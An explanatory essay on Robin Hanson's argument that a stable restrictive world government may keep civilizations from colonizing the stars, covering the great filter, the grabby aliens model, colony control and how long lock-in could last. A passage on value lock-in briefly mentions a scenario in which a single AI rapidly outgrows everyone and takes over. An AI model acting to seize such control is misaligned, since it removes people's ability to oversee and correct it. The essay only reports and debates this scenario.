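# Robin Hanson's argument that global governance could keep civilizations quiet

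## What are the great filter and a quiet civilization?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a civilization that learns to govern itself as a whole may forbid its members from settling other stars and so never become visible across the universe. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he names "a stable restrictive world govt" as the main obstacle humanity still faces in reaching the stars. World government here means a single authority that can enforce its rules everywhere a civilization lives.

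Hanson's claim builds on the idea of the great filter, which he set out in 1998, and on a statistical model of expanding alien civilizations, which he published with three co-authors in 2021.

### The great filter

The great filter is everything that stops dead matter from developing into a civilization visible across astronomical distances. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine stages on the way to such a civilization: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and finally an explosion of colonization. Biologists had plausible accounts of the early transitions, and technological optimists had one of the last. If all these accounts were right, the results should be visible across the sky. Yet nobody has found a star or galaxy that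 looks as if someone had rebuilt it, and ordinary physics accounts well for what astronomers see. Since nothing around the billion trillion stars in view seems to have reached the last stage, at least one transition must be far less likely than it looks.

Hanson's argument that civilizations will expand depends little on what most of their members want. Only a few members need to try an empty niche, and those who succeed multiply. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, for example, competing peoples in Europe filled the gap. But Hanson expects expansion only while a society has enough internal competition for many of its members to hold unpopular views and act on them. A civilization that ended this kind of competition would be an exception to his argument.

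We can estimate the rough size of the whole filter from the empty sky, but not where it lies. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Where Are They?*, it could be behind us or ahead of us. The future filter is the part that a civilization at humanity's present stage has yet to pass. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one planet in 10^24 (Hanson's rough count of the planets in view) ever produces a visible civilization. If one planet in 10^23 gets as far as humanity has, humanity's chance of going the rest of the way is one in ten. If one planet in 10^15 gets this far, the chance is one in a billion. The easier it was to get this far, the lower humanity's chance of going further, which is why Hanson regards the discovery of independent alien life as probably bad news, though worth having.

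### Hard steps and try-once steps

A hard step is an unlikely stage on the path that most planets never complete in the time they have, even though evolution can have hundreds of millions of years to produce it. The origin of complex cells is a common candidate. A try-once step is one that a planet or civilization passes or fails within a cosmically short time, with no second attempt. For instance, if life needs a certain type of solar system, a planet passes or fails that step when its system forms.

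When several hard steps must all be completed before a deadline, each takes about the same time on average in the rare successes, however hard it is. Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with someone who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. Without a time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails. In the successful ones, the two easy locks take about their usual time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, with another 0.24 hours left over at the end. The hundred-hour lock takes no longer than the ten-hour lock because these averages include only attempts that finished within the hour.

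On a planet that did produce advanced life, the gaps between hard steps should be roughly equal, however difficult each step was. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this way of modelling life's history in 1983, and cancer researchers had used the same mathematics since 1953 for cells that must collect several rare mutations. In this model, if a planet needs n hard steps and has time T, its chance of completing them all is proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

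In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of hard steps on Earth from two gaps in its timeline. The window for completing hard steps lasts about 5.4 billion years, from when Earth first became habitable until complex life can no longer survive here. If there were e hard steps, they should leave gaps of about 5.4/(e+1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the window opened, which gives e = 12.5. About 1.1 billion years remain before it closes, which gives e = 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Two gaps whose answers differ by a factor of three are weak support for a number later used as an exponent, so the range is probably more reliable than the middle value.

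Try-once steps do nothing to the exponent. They lower a planet's chance by a fixed factor, and extra time does not help.

Hanson thinks the future filter must consist mainly of steps of this kind. Another hard step would take hundreds of millions of years, and he expects humanity either to start expanding well before that or never to do so. Most of the disasters people usually fear don't qualify either, because a filter has to be close to irreversible. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, an earlier Overcoming Bias post, he reasons that a war or an asteroid that destroys civilization but spares complex cells would only cause a delay, since evolution would have perhaps 1.5 billion years to produce something like humans again. Although he later put world government first, in that post he was about equally worried by disasters of too little coordination and of too much, and he thought neither very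 likely.

### The grabby aliens model

The 2021 paper divides civilizations into loud and quiet. Loud ones expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold. Quiet ones, including humanity so far, lack at least one of these traits. The paper's model represents loud civilizations as "grabby", meaning that they also stop other such civilizations from arising in their space. The quiet civilizations that matter for Hanson's argument stay near their origin and end without much effect on the universe. A civilization can send radio signals and still be quiet, even if it broadcasts from a single star for a million years.

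In the model, grabby civilizations arise at random places. The chance that one has arisen at a given place by time t grows as (t/k)^n, where k is a constant that sets the timescale, but no new one can arise there once another grabby civilization has arrived. Each expands in all directions at the same speed s until it meets a neighbour. The model has three unknown numbers, n, k and s, and each can be estimated from something people can observe.

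The exponent n comes from the history of life on Earth, as above.

The timescale k comes from today's date. Hanson and his coauthors assume that if humanity ever gives rise to a grabby civilization, it will do so within about ten million years, a very short time on this scale. They can therefore treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as one sample of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, even if humanity never expands. They compare this to a visitor to a strange planet who can tell from the way things bounce that she could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth. She has learned something about the planet's gravity even if she never jumps.

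The speed s is estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations in the sky. Suppose one began a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. We can see it only if it began more than a billion years ago. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, it takes ten billion years to reach us, so it could have begun at any time in a nine-billion-year window and be visible now without having arrived. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the window shrinks to about 0.1 billion years. If it had begun before the window, it would already have arrived and we would not be here. Hanson explains this geometry in a 2021 post, *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*. He adds that any such civilization we could see would almost certainly look enormous, so better telescopes would not help much. Hanson and colleagues calculate that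 our not seeing any counts heavily against speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

From these three numbers, Hanson and his coauthors estimate that grabby civilizations control 40–50% of the volume of the universe now, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expanded too, they could meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. *Grabby Aliens* (2021), the team's press release, gives a rate of about one grabby civilization per million galaxies and an expansion speed of over half the speed of light. At the paper's average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, that is one grabby civilization per 10^14 stars, which is one way to state the size of the whole great filter.

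These are estimates about things nobody has seen. The paper says that grabby aliens expand very fast "if they exist", which is better wording than the press release's opening, "Aliens are real". The paper also says that its model is probably too simple. For example, all grabby civilizations in the model expand at the same speed, and none ever dies out on its own.

### Why humanity looks early

The main reason to believe any of this comes from a puzzle about timing, which Hanson summarized in 2022 on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robin Hanson*. The Sun is about five billion years old, while the average star will last about five trillion years, a thousand times longer. Under the rule for six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times longer than Earth is 1,000^6, or 10^18, times more likely to produce advanced life at some point, and most of that chance falls near the end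 of its life. A typical civilization should therefore appear trillions of years in the future, on an old planet around a small star, but we appeared when the universe was 13.8 billion years old.

The figure of 10^18 compares one long-lived planet with one Earth, and it is an upper limit because the rule assumes that the steps remain hard even over trillions of years. If some of them become easy given that much time, the ratio falls. The paper's more careful calculation adds up the chances of advanced life over stars that form at different dates and planets that last for different times, then ranks today's date among all the dates at which advanced life arrives. If planets can remain habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity falls within the earliest 1% under nearly every setting tested.

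Both calculations assume that the universe stays empty, an assumption that Hanson and his co-authors drop. If grabby civilizations fill all of space within a few billion years, no civilization can arise in empty space after that, so civilizations never appear late on old planets. Our date should then be compared only with those of civilizations that appear before space fills up. In one of the paper's worked scenarios, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of grabby civilizations begin between about 15 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang. Our date of 13.8 billion years is a little early by comparison, but not surprising.

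The obvious objection is that the longest-lasting planets may be unable to host advanced life. Nearly all very long-lived stars are small and dim, and a planet has to orbit close to such a star to keep warm. It may then keep one face permanently toward the star, be exposed to violent flares, receive too little ultraviolet light early on, or lose its atmosphere. If such planets cannot host advanced life, most of the supposed late civilizations would never appear, and we would not need a deadline to explain why we appeared when we did.

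The paper gives two replies. First, it finds that assuming small stars are much less hospitable is not enough, because they have to be ruled out almost entirely. Second, ruling them out requires assuming that advanced life can arise only along a path much like Earth's. Ocean worlds, which make up a large share of planets, would escape most of the listed problems.

The second reply shows that the objection rests on an assumption, but it does not show that anything lives on ocean worlds, and nobody knows whether anything does. If habitable lifetimes are limited to ten billion years, about the lifetime of the Sun, and there are still six hard steps, humanity ranks within the earliest 10.6% or so. Few people would conclude from a one-in-ten surprise that aliens fill half the universe, so the case for grabby civilizations is about as strong as the case that small stars can support advanced life.

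### What keeps the others quiet

Dave Moore, who has published his own work on the spread of alien civilizations, welcomed the grabby aliens model in a 2022 review on the website Centauri Dreams, though he questioned some of its assumptions. He observes that many explanations of why we see no aliens rely on every civilization having some shared motive for staying home, even though a single exception could settle a galaxy. The grabby aliens model avoids this problem because it requires only a few civilizations to expand and allows any number of others to stay quiet.

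Hanson and colleagues write R for the number of quiet civilizations per grabby one, so each quiet civilization has a 1/R chance of turning grabby. If humanity is typical, this is also its own chance, and R measures the future filter. Their model does not determine R, but it does show what different values would imply. By their middle estimate, R must exceed ten thousand before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilizations last a million years, R must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active there now. A large R would therefore improve our chances of picking up alien signals but make humanity less likely to spread. When one of the researchers polled Twitter users about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5.

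The model also doesn't explain why a civilization stays quiet. Hanson and his coauthors deliberately say little about quiet civilizations, beyond assuming that they have no great effect on the cosmos. Their data on Earth's past are timings, and a try-once step can't be detected from timings. Extinction, indifference, an unforeseen technical barrier and a government that forbids departure would all fit the equations equally well. Hanson's argument about governance is a separate proposal about the cause, which he draws from trends in human history.

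## How could a world government keep a civilization from expanding?

Among historical trends, Hanson relies most on the growth of human organizations. He expects it to end in a world government that would see free settlements around other stars as a threat to most of what it does.

Hanson made this argument in several posts on Overcoming Bias. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* dates from 2021 or soon after. He wrote it when he had recently been thinking about grabby aliens and UFOs, and he announced his theory of UFOs in a tweet on 30 March 2021 (reproduced in the website Fourmilab's *April 12, 2021 Archives*). *Beware Competent World Govt* was online by 20 June 2026 and *Our Likely Future Filter* by 25 July 2026, but it is unclear which he wrote first.

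### The steps of the argument

1. Human organizations keep growing in size and scope. For at least a million years, foragers enforced norms within a single band. Farming societies enforced laws over many more people, and countries today enforce a good many worldwide norms through their own laws. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson concludes that much stronger global governance is likely over the coming centuries.

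2. People want governments to manage shared problems. Hanson observes in the same post that few people favour governing on a smaller scale. Even when a government keeps failing at a task, as in the war on drugs, it usually gets more money and power. Futurists often want global control of economic competition, population growth and changes in our descendants' values. Hanson expects artificial life to speed up natural selection within a few centuries, so these problems would get worse just when a strong world government existed to deal with them.

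3. Independent colonies would escape that management. A colony that could change its own rules might let its population explode, adopt very different values or outcompete industries at home. Its independence would also lower the status of the people running the central government. Those reasons come from *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson adds that the colonists' descendants, by then powerful and perhaps very strange, could contest control of Earth itself.

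4. Distance makes colonies nearly impossible to govern. Hanson points out in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that distant colonists can't easily wait for central approval of their decisions. Nor can they take part in government as equals without slowing the whole process down dramatically.

5. One escape undoes every earlier success. If a single group of descendants becomes grabby, it makes no difference how many others stayed under control. The same post calls this the "single failure problem". Hanson expects it to get worse as colonies multiply, spread further apart and acquire better technology.

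6. The authorities therefore ban interstellar colonization. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson thinks they may still allow it within "some manageable limits". In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he adds that the government enforcing the ban could last indefinitely.

The claims about growing organizations and public demand are extrapolations from history, and readers of the blog Overcoming Bias disputed both. One commenter replied that the UN, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the EU, the most likely forerunners of a world government, are all getting weaker. Another objected that a person who wants to decide everyone's future does not necessarily want a shared government to decide it.

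The UN's weakness over a few decades is little evidence against a trend toward larger groups that Hanson traces over a million years. A bigger problem is that every merger in that trend produced a group that still had outside rivals. A world government would have none, and nobody knows whether people will unite on that scale without an outsider to unite against.

It is easier to believe that the authorities would want a ban. A reader of the 2021 post suggested that imperial Rome stopped expanding at the height of its power because conquest produced rich, popular generals who threatened the emperor. A ban might also cost the home system little. The same reader noted that the speed of light would make most colonies a financial loss to the system that founded them, much as children are to parents in rich countries.

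Hanson acknowledges that a civilization that stays home will be at a great disadvantage if it ever meets a grabby one. But he doubts that people would give much weight to a danger perhaps a billion years away when they have more immediate concerns, and they could always tell themselves that nobody has proved grabby aliens exist.

### Why control is easier around one star

Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest other star. A government on Earth could therefore exchange messages with an outpost near Neptune within a day. If inspectors there noticed someone building an unauthorized starship, they could report it and receive orders long before the ship was ready to leave.

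One of Hanson's readers considered a colony 25 light years away. The government could send a governor and a garrison, but sending a question to Earth and getting an answer would take 50 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, replacement troops would need 250 years to arrive. By then the descendants of the first garrison would have lived in the colony for generations, and the reader saw no reason for them to still obey Earth.

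A government that lets nobody leave has only one star system to watch, and each colony it allows adds another place where unauthorized expansion could start. Suppose, for illustration, that each colony has a 1% chance per century of starting to expand without permission, whatever the others do. A government with 100 colonies then has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through a century without a failure, and a government with 1,000 colonies has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000).

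The same arithmetic applies within a divided civilization. If ten independent powers share the solar system, and each is 80% likely to keep its people from leaving, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Unless the powers bind one another by agreement, the most permissive one determines whether the civilization expands. Ming China withdrew from exploration and, as a commenter noted, even moved many communities away from the coast, but Europe still explored. Hanson's argument therefore requires an authority that reaches everyone, not just widespread dislike of colonization.

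### Who would win the struggle?

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that expansion will plausibly become the great ideological divide of the future, between authorities who use a strong world government to prevent it and rebels who look for a way to expand anyway. He does not say who wins. The post is partly playful. He thinks the conflict would make good fiction because of its high stakes and enormous scale, and he asks for someone to write it.

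To win, the authorities would need a much better government than any that exists. In an older post, *World Government*, Hanson expected the world to try a world government soon and the attempt to end badly, with many people vowing "never again". He advised anyone who wanted a world government in the long run to work first on better governance mechanisms, because a later and better attempt would be more likely to last.

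Hanson has invented one such mechanism, futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies to meet them. Voters choose a measurable outcome. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on that outcome in two markets, one where bets count only if the policy is adopted and one where they count only if it is not. The government adopts the policy if the market prices imply a better outcome with it than without it.

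In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrying use of futarchy, the form of government he invented, which is to run a world government. Existing forms of government seem to him less competent and less accountable as they grow. They would also meet strong resistance if they tried to rule the whole world, so a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy might be far more competent. It wouldn't directly make people accept a world government, but it could help that government manage their resistance.

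A futarchy's effect on expansion would depend on its goal. Hanson thinks that a large regional futarchy could get humanity to the stars if it were committed to a widely revered long-term goal that a collapse of civilization would defeat. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals.

That second goal could lead to a ban on colonization. If someone proposed forbidding private starships, and traders judged that independent colonies might one day threaten the government's survival, the market would favour the ban, whatever the traders themselves thought about settling the galaxy. So the better mechanisms that Hanson once recommended as preparation for a world government could also make a restrictive one last.

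### Cultural drift

Hanson adds that a self-preserving futarchy might allow cultural drift to "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". Cultural drift is his term for changes in a culture's values that competition between cultures no longer corrects. As a result, the values become less adaptive, meaning that they do less to help the people who hold them survive and reproduce.

When the world had many separate cultures, one that adopted harmful values tended to shrink, lose wars or copy its more successful neighbours. More communication, travel and trade have since merged much of this variety into a world culture, which also changes faster. Fewer separate cultures remain that could show when its values have stopped working. Hanson summarized this idea in the title of a September 2026 post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

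Futurists want a world government to control changes in values because they fear descendants who no longer share ours. Hanson instead fears that values will change without any process to weed out the bad ones. A government that suppresses competition makes this more likely, even if it keeps everyone's values similar.

In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson argues that drift helps bring about the restrictive government. He says world culture is becoming more focused on moral outrage as it merges, while states grow larger, more centralized and more capable. If both trends continue, he expects a relatively "totalitarian" world government that imposes its morals on more areas of life and represses dissent more effectively. He says drift and decaying government may bring down our civilization first, but he expects the same trends in later civilizations and in a society dominated by human-level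 AIs.

A ban on leaving would also block a lasting cure for cultural drift, because independent colonies across a galaxy would have enough variety to restart what Hanson considers healthy cultural evolution.

More competent government could worsen cultural drift or help counter it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* (online by 19 December 2025), Hanson suggests that past societies had so much competition partly because their governments were too weak to replace it. More competent governments could manage with less competition and so let their cultures drift further. Yet he also hopes to use futarchy against drift and can't think of a more promising solution. He expects places that direct futarchy toward adaptive goals to do much better and places that direct it elsewhere to decline faster. He thinks this wider spread of outcomes would help adaptation in the long run, though the transition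 might be painful.

That reassurance depends on there being several independent governments. Other countries can overtake a country whose futarchy pursues a harmful goal, or learn from its mistake. A world government would have no outsiders to do either, and the competence that helps a single country would keep the mistake in place.

### Four endpoints

Hanson concludes *Our Likely Future Filter* by sorting possible distant futures into four endpoints. He hopes for free colonization, in which independent expeditions leave the solar system and their descendants soon fill the galaxy with varied cultures. He acknowledges that people on Earth might soon have to defend it against those descendants.

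Another endpoint is a catastrophe so severe that no new civilization arises before Earth can no longer support advanced life. Hanson says Earth has half a billion years left before that point, less than half the 1.1 billion in the 2021 grabby aliens paper. He thinks such a catastrophe would be hard to cause even with the shorter time, and that a full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough.

A government might also allow colonization but keep every colony under permanent control, so that none could threaten Earth or restart cultural evolution. Hanson thinks this is "crazy hard" and includes it only for completeness. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to prevent anarchy in a settled galaxy, also argues that distance makes central authority far harder, and proposes superintelligent AI surveillance aboard every probe. An overseer that travels with the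 colonists would not have to wait years for orders. If this worked, it would address Hanson's reason for expecting a ban, because a government could permit colonies without losing control of them. But the surveillance would have to work on every probe for as long as the colonies lasted, so a single failure could still let a colony escape control.

The remaining possibility is an entrenched world government that lets no colonists leave. Hanson thinks such a government could become so stable that it would effectively last forever. Once there was no new technology left to discover, it would only have to maintain its abilities and its hold on Earth, and would not need to be flexible or inventive. He considers this the largest part of the future filter, which in his scheme is everything that leads to an outcome other than free colonization.

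Hanson doesn't assign probabilities to the four endpoints. He says only that his "best guess" puts a substantial amount of the great filter ahead of us. He ranks the endpoints largely by elimination. Total catastrophe and permanent control of colonies both seem too difficult, so a government that blocks departure ranks first. This reasoning works only if the list is complete, but there are at least two other ways for a civilization to stay home.

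A civilization might also stay home because nobody chooses to leave, even though everyone is free to. A reader of the post saw no strong enough motive for such an expensive, slow and risky journey. If people were willing to pay for that kind of protection against asteroids, the reader argued, they would already have colonized the deep ocean. Hanson's answer in 1998 was that only a few members of a civilization need to try. That answer is good if a small group can afford a starship, but weaker if a voyage takes the resources of a whole society.

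Hanson later warned, in the opening of his October 2026 post *Directed Culture Trials*, that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to drive adaptation. If that cycle continued until Earth became uninhabitable, nobody would ever settle another star, even without a final catastrophe or an immortal government.

### The UFO conjecture

Hanson also suggests that if any UFOs are alien, the aliens behind them probably ended up under an entrenched government of this kind. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he assumes that such visitors would probably be many millions of years more advanced than us. They could have filled the galaxy in that time but have not, so he infers that they must have stopped every part of their civilization from expanding, which would take a strong and lasting world government. He thinks their obvious reason for coming here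 would be to enforce the same rule on humanity.

The hardest part to explain is why such visitors would let people glimpse them. Hanson conjectured that they want to gain status by impressing us. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that advanced aliens would have much better ways to gain status than disreputable UFO stories, and that we would see nothing if they wanted to leave us alone. According to *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hanson's explanation is one of many and not necessarily the most plausible.

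Hanson gave a one-in-ten chance that aliens waiting here would be somewhat evasive, neither hiding completely nor announcing themselves. When readers objected that this served no sensible goal, he replied in *On UFOs-As-Aliens Priors* that human societies also do things that look self-defeating, such as fighting wars or no longer having children. This makes odd behaviour by aliens less surprising, but the same argument could explain almost any behaviour, so it gives little support to his particular story.

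Hanson's argument about humanity's future does not depend on alien visitors. None of its six steps mentions them, and Hanson says he would expect the same conflict even if no UFO is alien. Visitors would give him a precedent of a world government that had enforced a ban on expansion for millions of years, and he has no other example of a world government of any kind.

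## Could such a government last, and how many civilizations would it stop?

A world government could keep humanity at home for good only if it formed, survived for an enormous time and let nobody leave while it lasted. Similar governments would have to do the same on most planets that produce a civilization to explain much of why we see no aliens. Hanson's historical trends bear on whether such a government will form, but most of his readers' objections are about whether it could survive.

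### Will a world government form?

Hanson counts informal agreement as global governance, along with formal bodies like the UN and the World Trade Organization, whose weakness the commenter pointed out. In his 2021 blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that countries' policies on pandemics, medicine, finance, schools, nuclear power, aviation and media have converged. He thinks policymakers now belong to one international community and are reluctant to depart far from its consensus. If he is right, countries can end up with much the same rules even while the UN stays weak.

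Countries with similar rules are still far from having a global body that can enforce them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi says global bodies would become a world government if they could use force to carry out their decisions directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't do this. It helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it concludes are trying to build weapons, but it can't make them stop. A ban on starships would need direct enforcement, because a country determined to launch one could do without such help.

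Assadi finds that history supports two opposite forecasts. Like Hanson, he sees a trend toward larger units, which he traces back to single cells, and if it continues, it will lead to a world government. But no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Assadi warns against expecting a world government to grow only out of today's institutions. Someone in the year 600 guessing which state might come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. A world government could also arise through conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15%, roughly that of the United States or China today, to 95%. But several countries could accelerate together, and wealth may not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy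 is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

A ban might not need a world government. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, Hanson allowed that an equivalent global coalition could block expansion. Assadi gives examples of people who solved shared problems with no ruler above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Countries similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Future states might also put large deposits in escrow, or jointly build machines that enforce a treaty automatically. A starship ban would be harder, because one successful cheat would defeat it.

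Assadi writes about a future that competition shapes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can ignore their competitors. The chance of such a future is at least the chance that none of the three appears. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming those listed before it don't appear, would put that minimum at one in eight. Assadi recommends no particular figures and argues only that a competitive future is hard to dismiss. The evidence on world government likewise supports little more than the conclusion that it is hard to dismiss.

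The possibility that defenders would have the advantage also weakens Hanson's account of why a government would want a ban. If Earth could easily hold off its colonists' descendants, its rulers would have less to fear from letting the colonists leave.

### Would it last?

In the same post on future filters, Hanson once found it hard to imagine a lockdown lasting as long as a civilization capable of reaching other stars. To last that long, a government would need a very low risk of failure. If it had the same chance p of failing every year, its chance of surviving the 500 million years that Hanson thinks Earth has left to support advanced life would be (1 − p)^500,000,000. For that chance to be one half, p would have to be about 1.4 in a billion.

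One of Hanson's readers cited ancient Egypt, which lasted three or four thousand years, as the most durable civilization so far. A state with an even chance of lasting 4,000 years has about a 1.7 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, which is 125,000 times too high.

That comparison is a little unfair to Hanson, because a government can fall without anyone leaving the solar system. His argument requires only that the risk of escape be tiny. If one collapse in a hundred led to interstellar settlement before a new restrictive government took over, each government could fail about once every seven million years and the odds would be the same. Even seven million years is far longer than any institution people have built has lasted.

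Hanson himself made much of the case that world governments decay. *Will World Government Rot?* separates systems that keep improving, such as biospheres and competitive industries, from systems that rot, such as organisms, large software programs, legal codes and empires. In software, programmers patch a program to add features or to suit new hardware, and the patches tie together parts that were once separate. Each further change becomes harder, until people throw the program away and write a new one. Hanson did not decide which group global governance belongs to, but he asked whether keeping it simple and modular might be enough to stop it from rotting.

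Hanson later added evidence about real states to the post. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied states using a method normally applied to human mortality. The sample was 324 premodern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, but a state's risk of ending rose for about its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia.

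Hanson cites the study as a sign of decay, but the levelling off somewhat helps his later argument, since it means that very old states did not keep growing more fragile. However, a steady risk that lets a few states survive for thousands of years would still end practically all of them within a million years. These states also had neighbours who could conquer them, and a world government would not, so they are imperfect evidence either way.

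The best reason to think that a rotten world government might survive is that it would have no neighbours. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even protect it, because officials can apply a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous change. In his blog post *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says that totalitarian states last only if they solve the problem of succession. While free countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no free countries to influence its future leaders and no rivals to fall behind.

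Caplan's argument fits Hanson's expectation that innovation will eventually run out. Assadi gives a reason to expect this in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea: if the laws of nature are fixed, most tasks probably have a best method, and progress must slow as people approach it. Software would then need fewer patches, and perhaps laws would too. But the government would first have to survive the centuries in which technology was still changing, and after that it would face ice ages, epidemics and quarrels among its own officials.

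### Many attempts

Readers also saw a contradiction in Hanson's views. One asked why a world government's culture would stay the same for half a billion years if cultures drift when they have no competitors. Hanson replied that a stable, restrictive government might appear only after many civilizations had risen and fallen.

This means that he doesn't need the typical world government to last. An occasional one is enough, because every collapse leads to another attempt and a government that never collapses ends the series. As a second illustration, give each civilization a chance g of falling under a permanent government and a chance c of settling other stars first. Otherwise it collapses and a new civilization rises. The chance that permanent government comes first is

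g + g(1 − g − c) + g(1 − g − c)² + … = g/(g + c).

If g = 8% and c = 2%, nine in ten civilizations collapse, but the series still has an 80% chance of ending in lock-in. The series lasts ten civilizations on average.

The formula assumes that every collapse leads to a recovery, that there is time for as many attempts as it takes, and that each attempt is independent and has the same odds. Recovery may be harder the second time. One reader worried that a later civilization would have no easily mined oil or metals. Hanson answered that it would probably still have recipes for solar cells and batteries. If 5% of civilizations collapsed with no successor, the process would end in lock-in only 53% of the time, but in expansion only 13% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, Earth would fall silent without any lasting government.

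Only the ratio of g to c affects the 80%. Chances of 0.08% and 0.02% give the same result but take a thousand civilizations to reach it. Swapping the two chances makes expansion the outcome 80% of the time. Repetition alone therefore doesn't support Hanson's argument. His argument requires lock-in to be more likely than escape in each civilization, and he has offered no estimate of either chance.

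He also needs the lock-in to be permanent. When a reader objected that none of his endpoints seemed able to hold for half a billion years, Hanson answered that free colonization could, since nobody can reverse a galaxy full of colonists. That is a good answer, but it makes his forecast harder to defend, because colonists have to succeed only once. If each "permanent" government lasts 50 million years, Earth has time for about ten of them. If each has an 80% chance of prevailing over would-be colonists, the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

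### Could AI make institutions more durable?

People die, and their successors want different things. Assadi argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might remove this source of change. AGI systems need not age, and they could keep exact copies of a detailed set of values, use error correction to protect them, and restore an earlier version if their goals began to drift. If such systems made the main decisions and enforced the law, a government might keep the same aims indefinitely.

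The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replied that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal, and software degrades even though it doesn't die. He thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios came close to permanent control, the one in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else and takes over, and he had long been sceptical of it.

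Hanson's two positions differ mainly in how long he thinks a freeze in values could last. The 2022 review already warned that central powers strong enough to limit competition could cause such a freeze, and it criticized MacAskill for overlooking this danger in his own proposals. In 2022, Hanson took comfort that any power dominating Earth would have to compete with grabby aliens in roughly a billion years. But by his later figure, Earth will stop supporting advanced life in half that time, so the aliens would probably arrive too late.

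His objection about software is also weaker against a government that wants nothing new. Programs rot mostly because people keep changing them and the machines they run on. A government that froze both could keep an exact copy running for a very long time, but it would then handle surprises badly. It is also unclear whether anyone could give AGI systems a precise set of values to preserve. Assadi discusses whether such systems could make binding promises to one another, and notes that if they resemble today's machine learning systems, they may understand and control their own code little better than people understand their brains.

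More recently, "Persistent Path-Dependence", an essay in Forethought's collection *Better Futures*, argues that choices with extremely lasting effects are likely, and soon, because control over the future will increase and disruption will decrease. A regime that is secure for a while can use the time to make itself more secure. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that medicine might one day extend lives faster than people age.

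If that is possible, a government need not start with a yearly risk of one in a billion. Suppose its risk of failure is 10% in its first century and halves every century after that. Its chance of never failing is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%, and most of the danger is over within a few hundred years. No institution, including the premodern states, has ever shown a risk that keeps falling like this, but half a billion years of stability is much easier to imagine this way than with a government that is that reliable from the start.

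### Must a filter stop nearly everyone?

Even a government that held Earth forever would explain little about why the sky is quiet unless the same thing happened elsewhere. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, objected to many proposed filters because the great filter has to stop almost every civilization, and disasters such as nuclear war and global warming are not that thorough. Global warming might ruin nine civilizations in ten, but occasionally one would reach space first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, raises the problem that Dave Moore saw in explanations that depend on a shared motive, such as a wish to hide.

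Unlike a shared preference for staying home, a world government doesn't need every member of its civilization to agree, because it can stop the dissenters. But it has no power over other civilizations, and some of those may never unite under one government.

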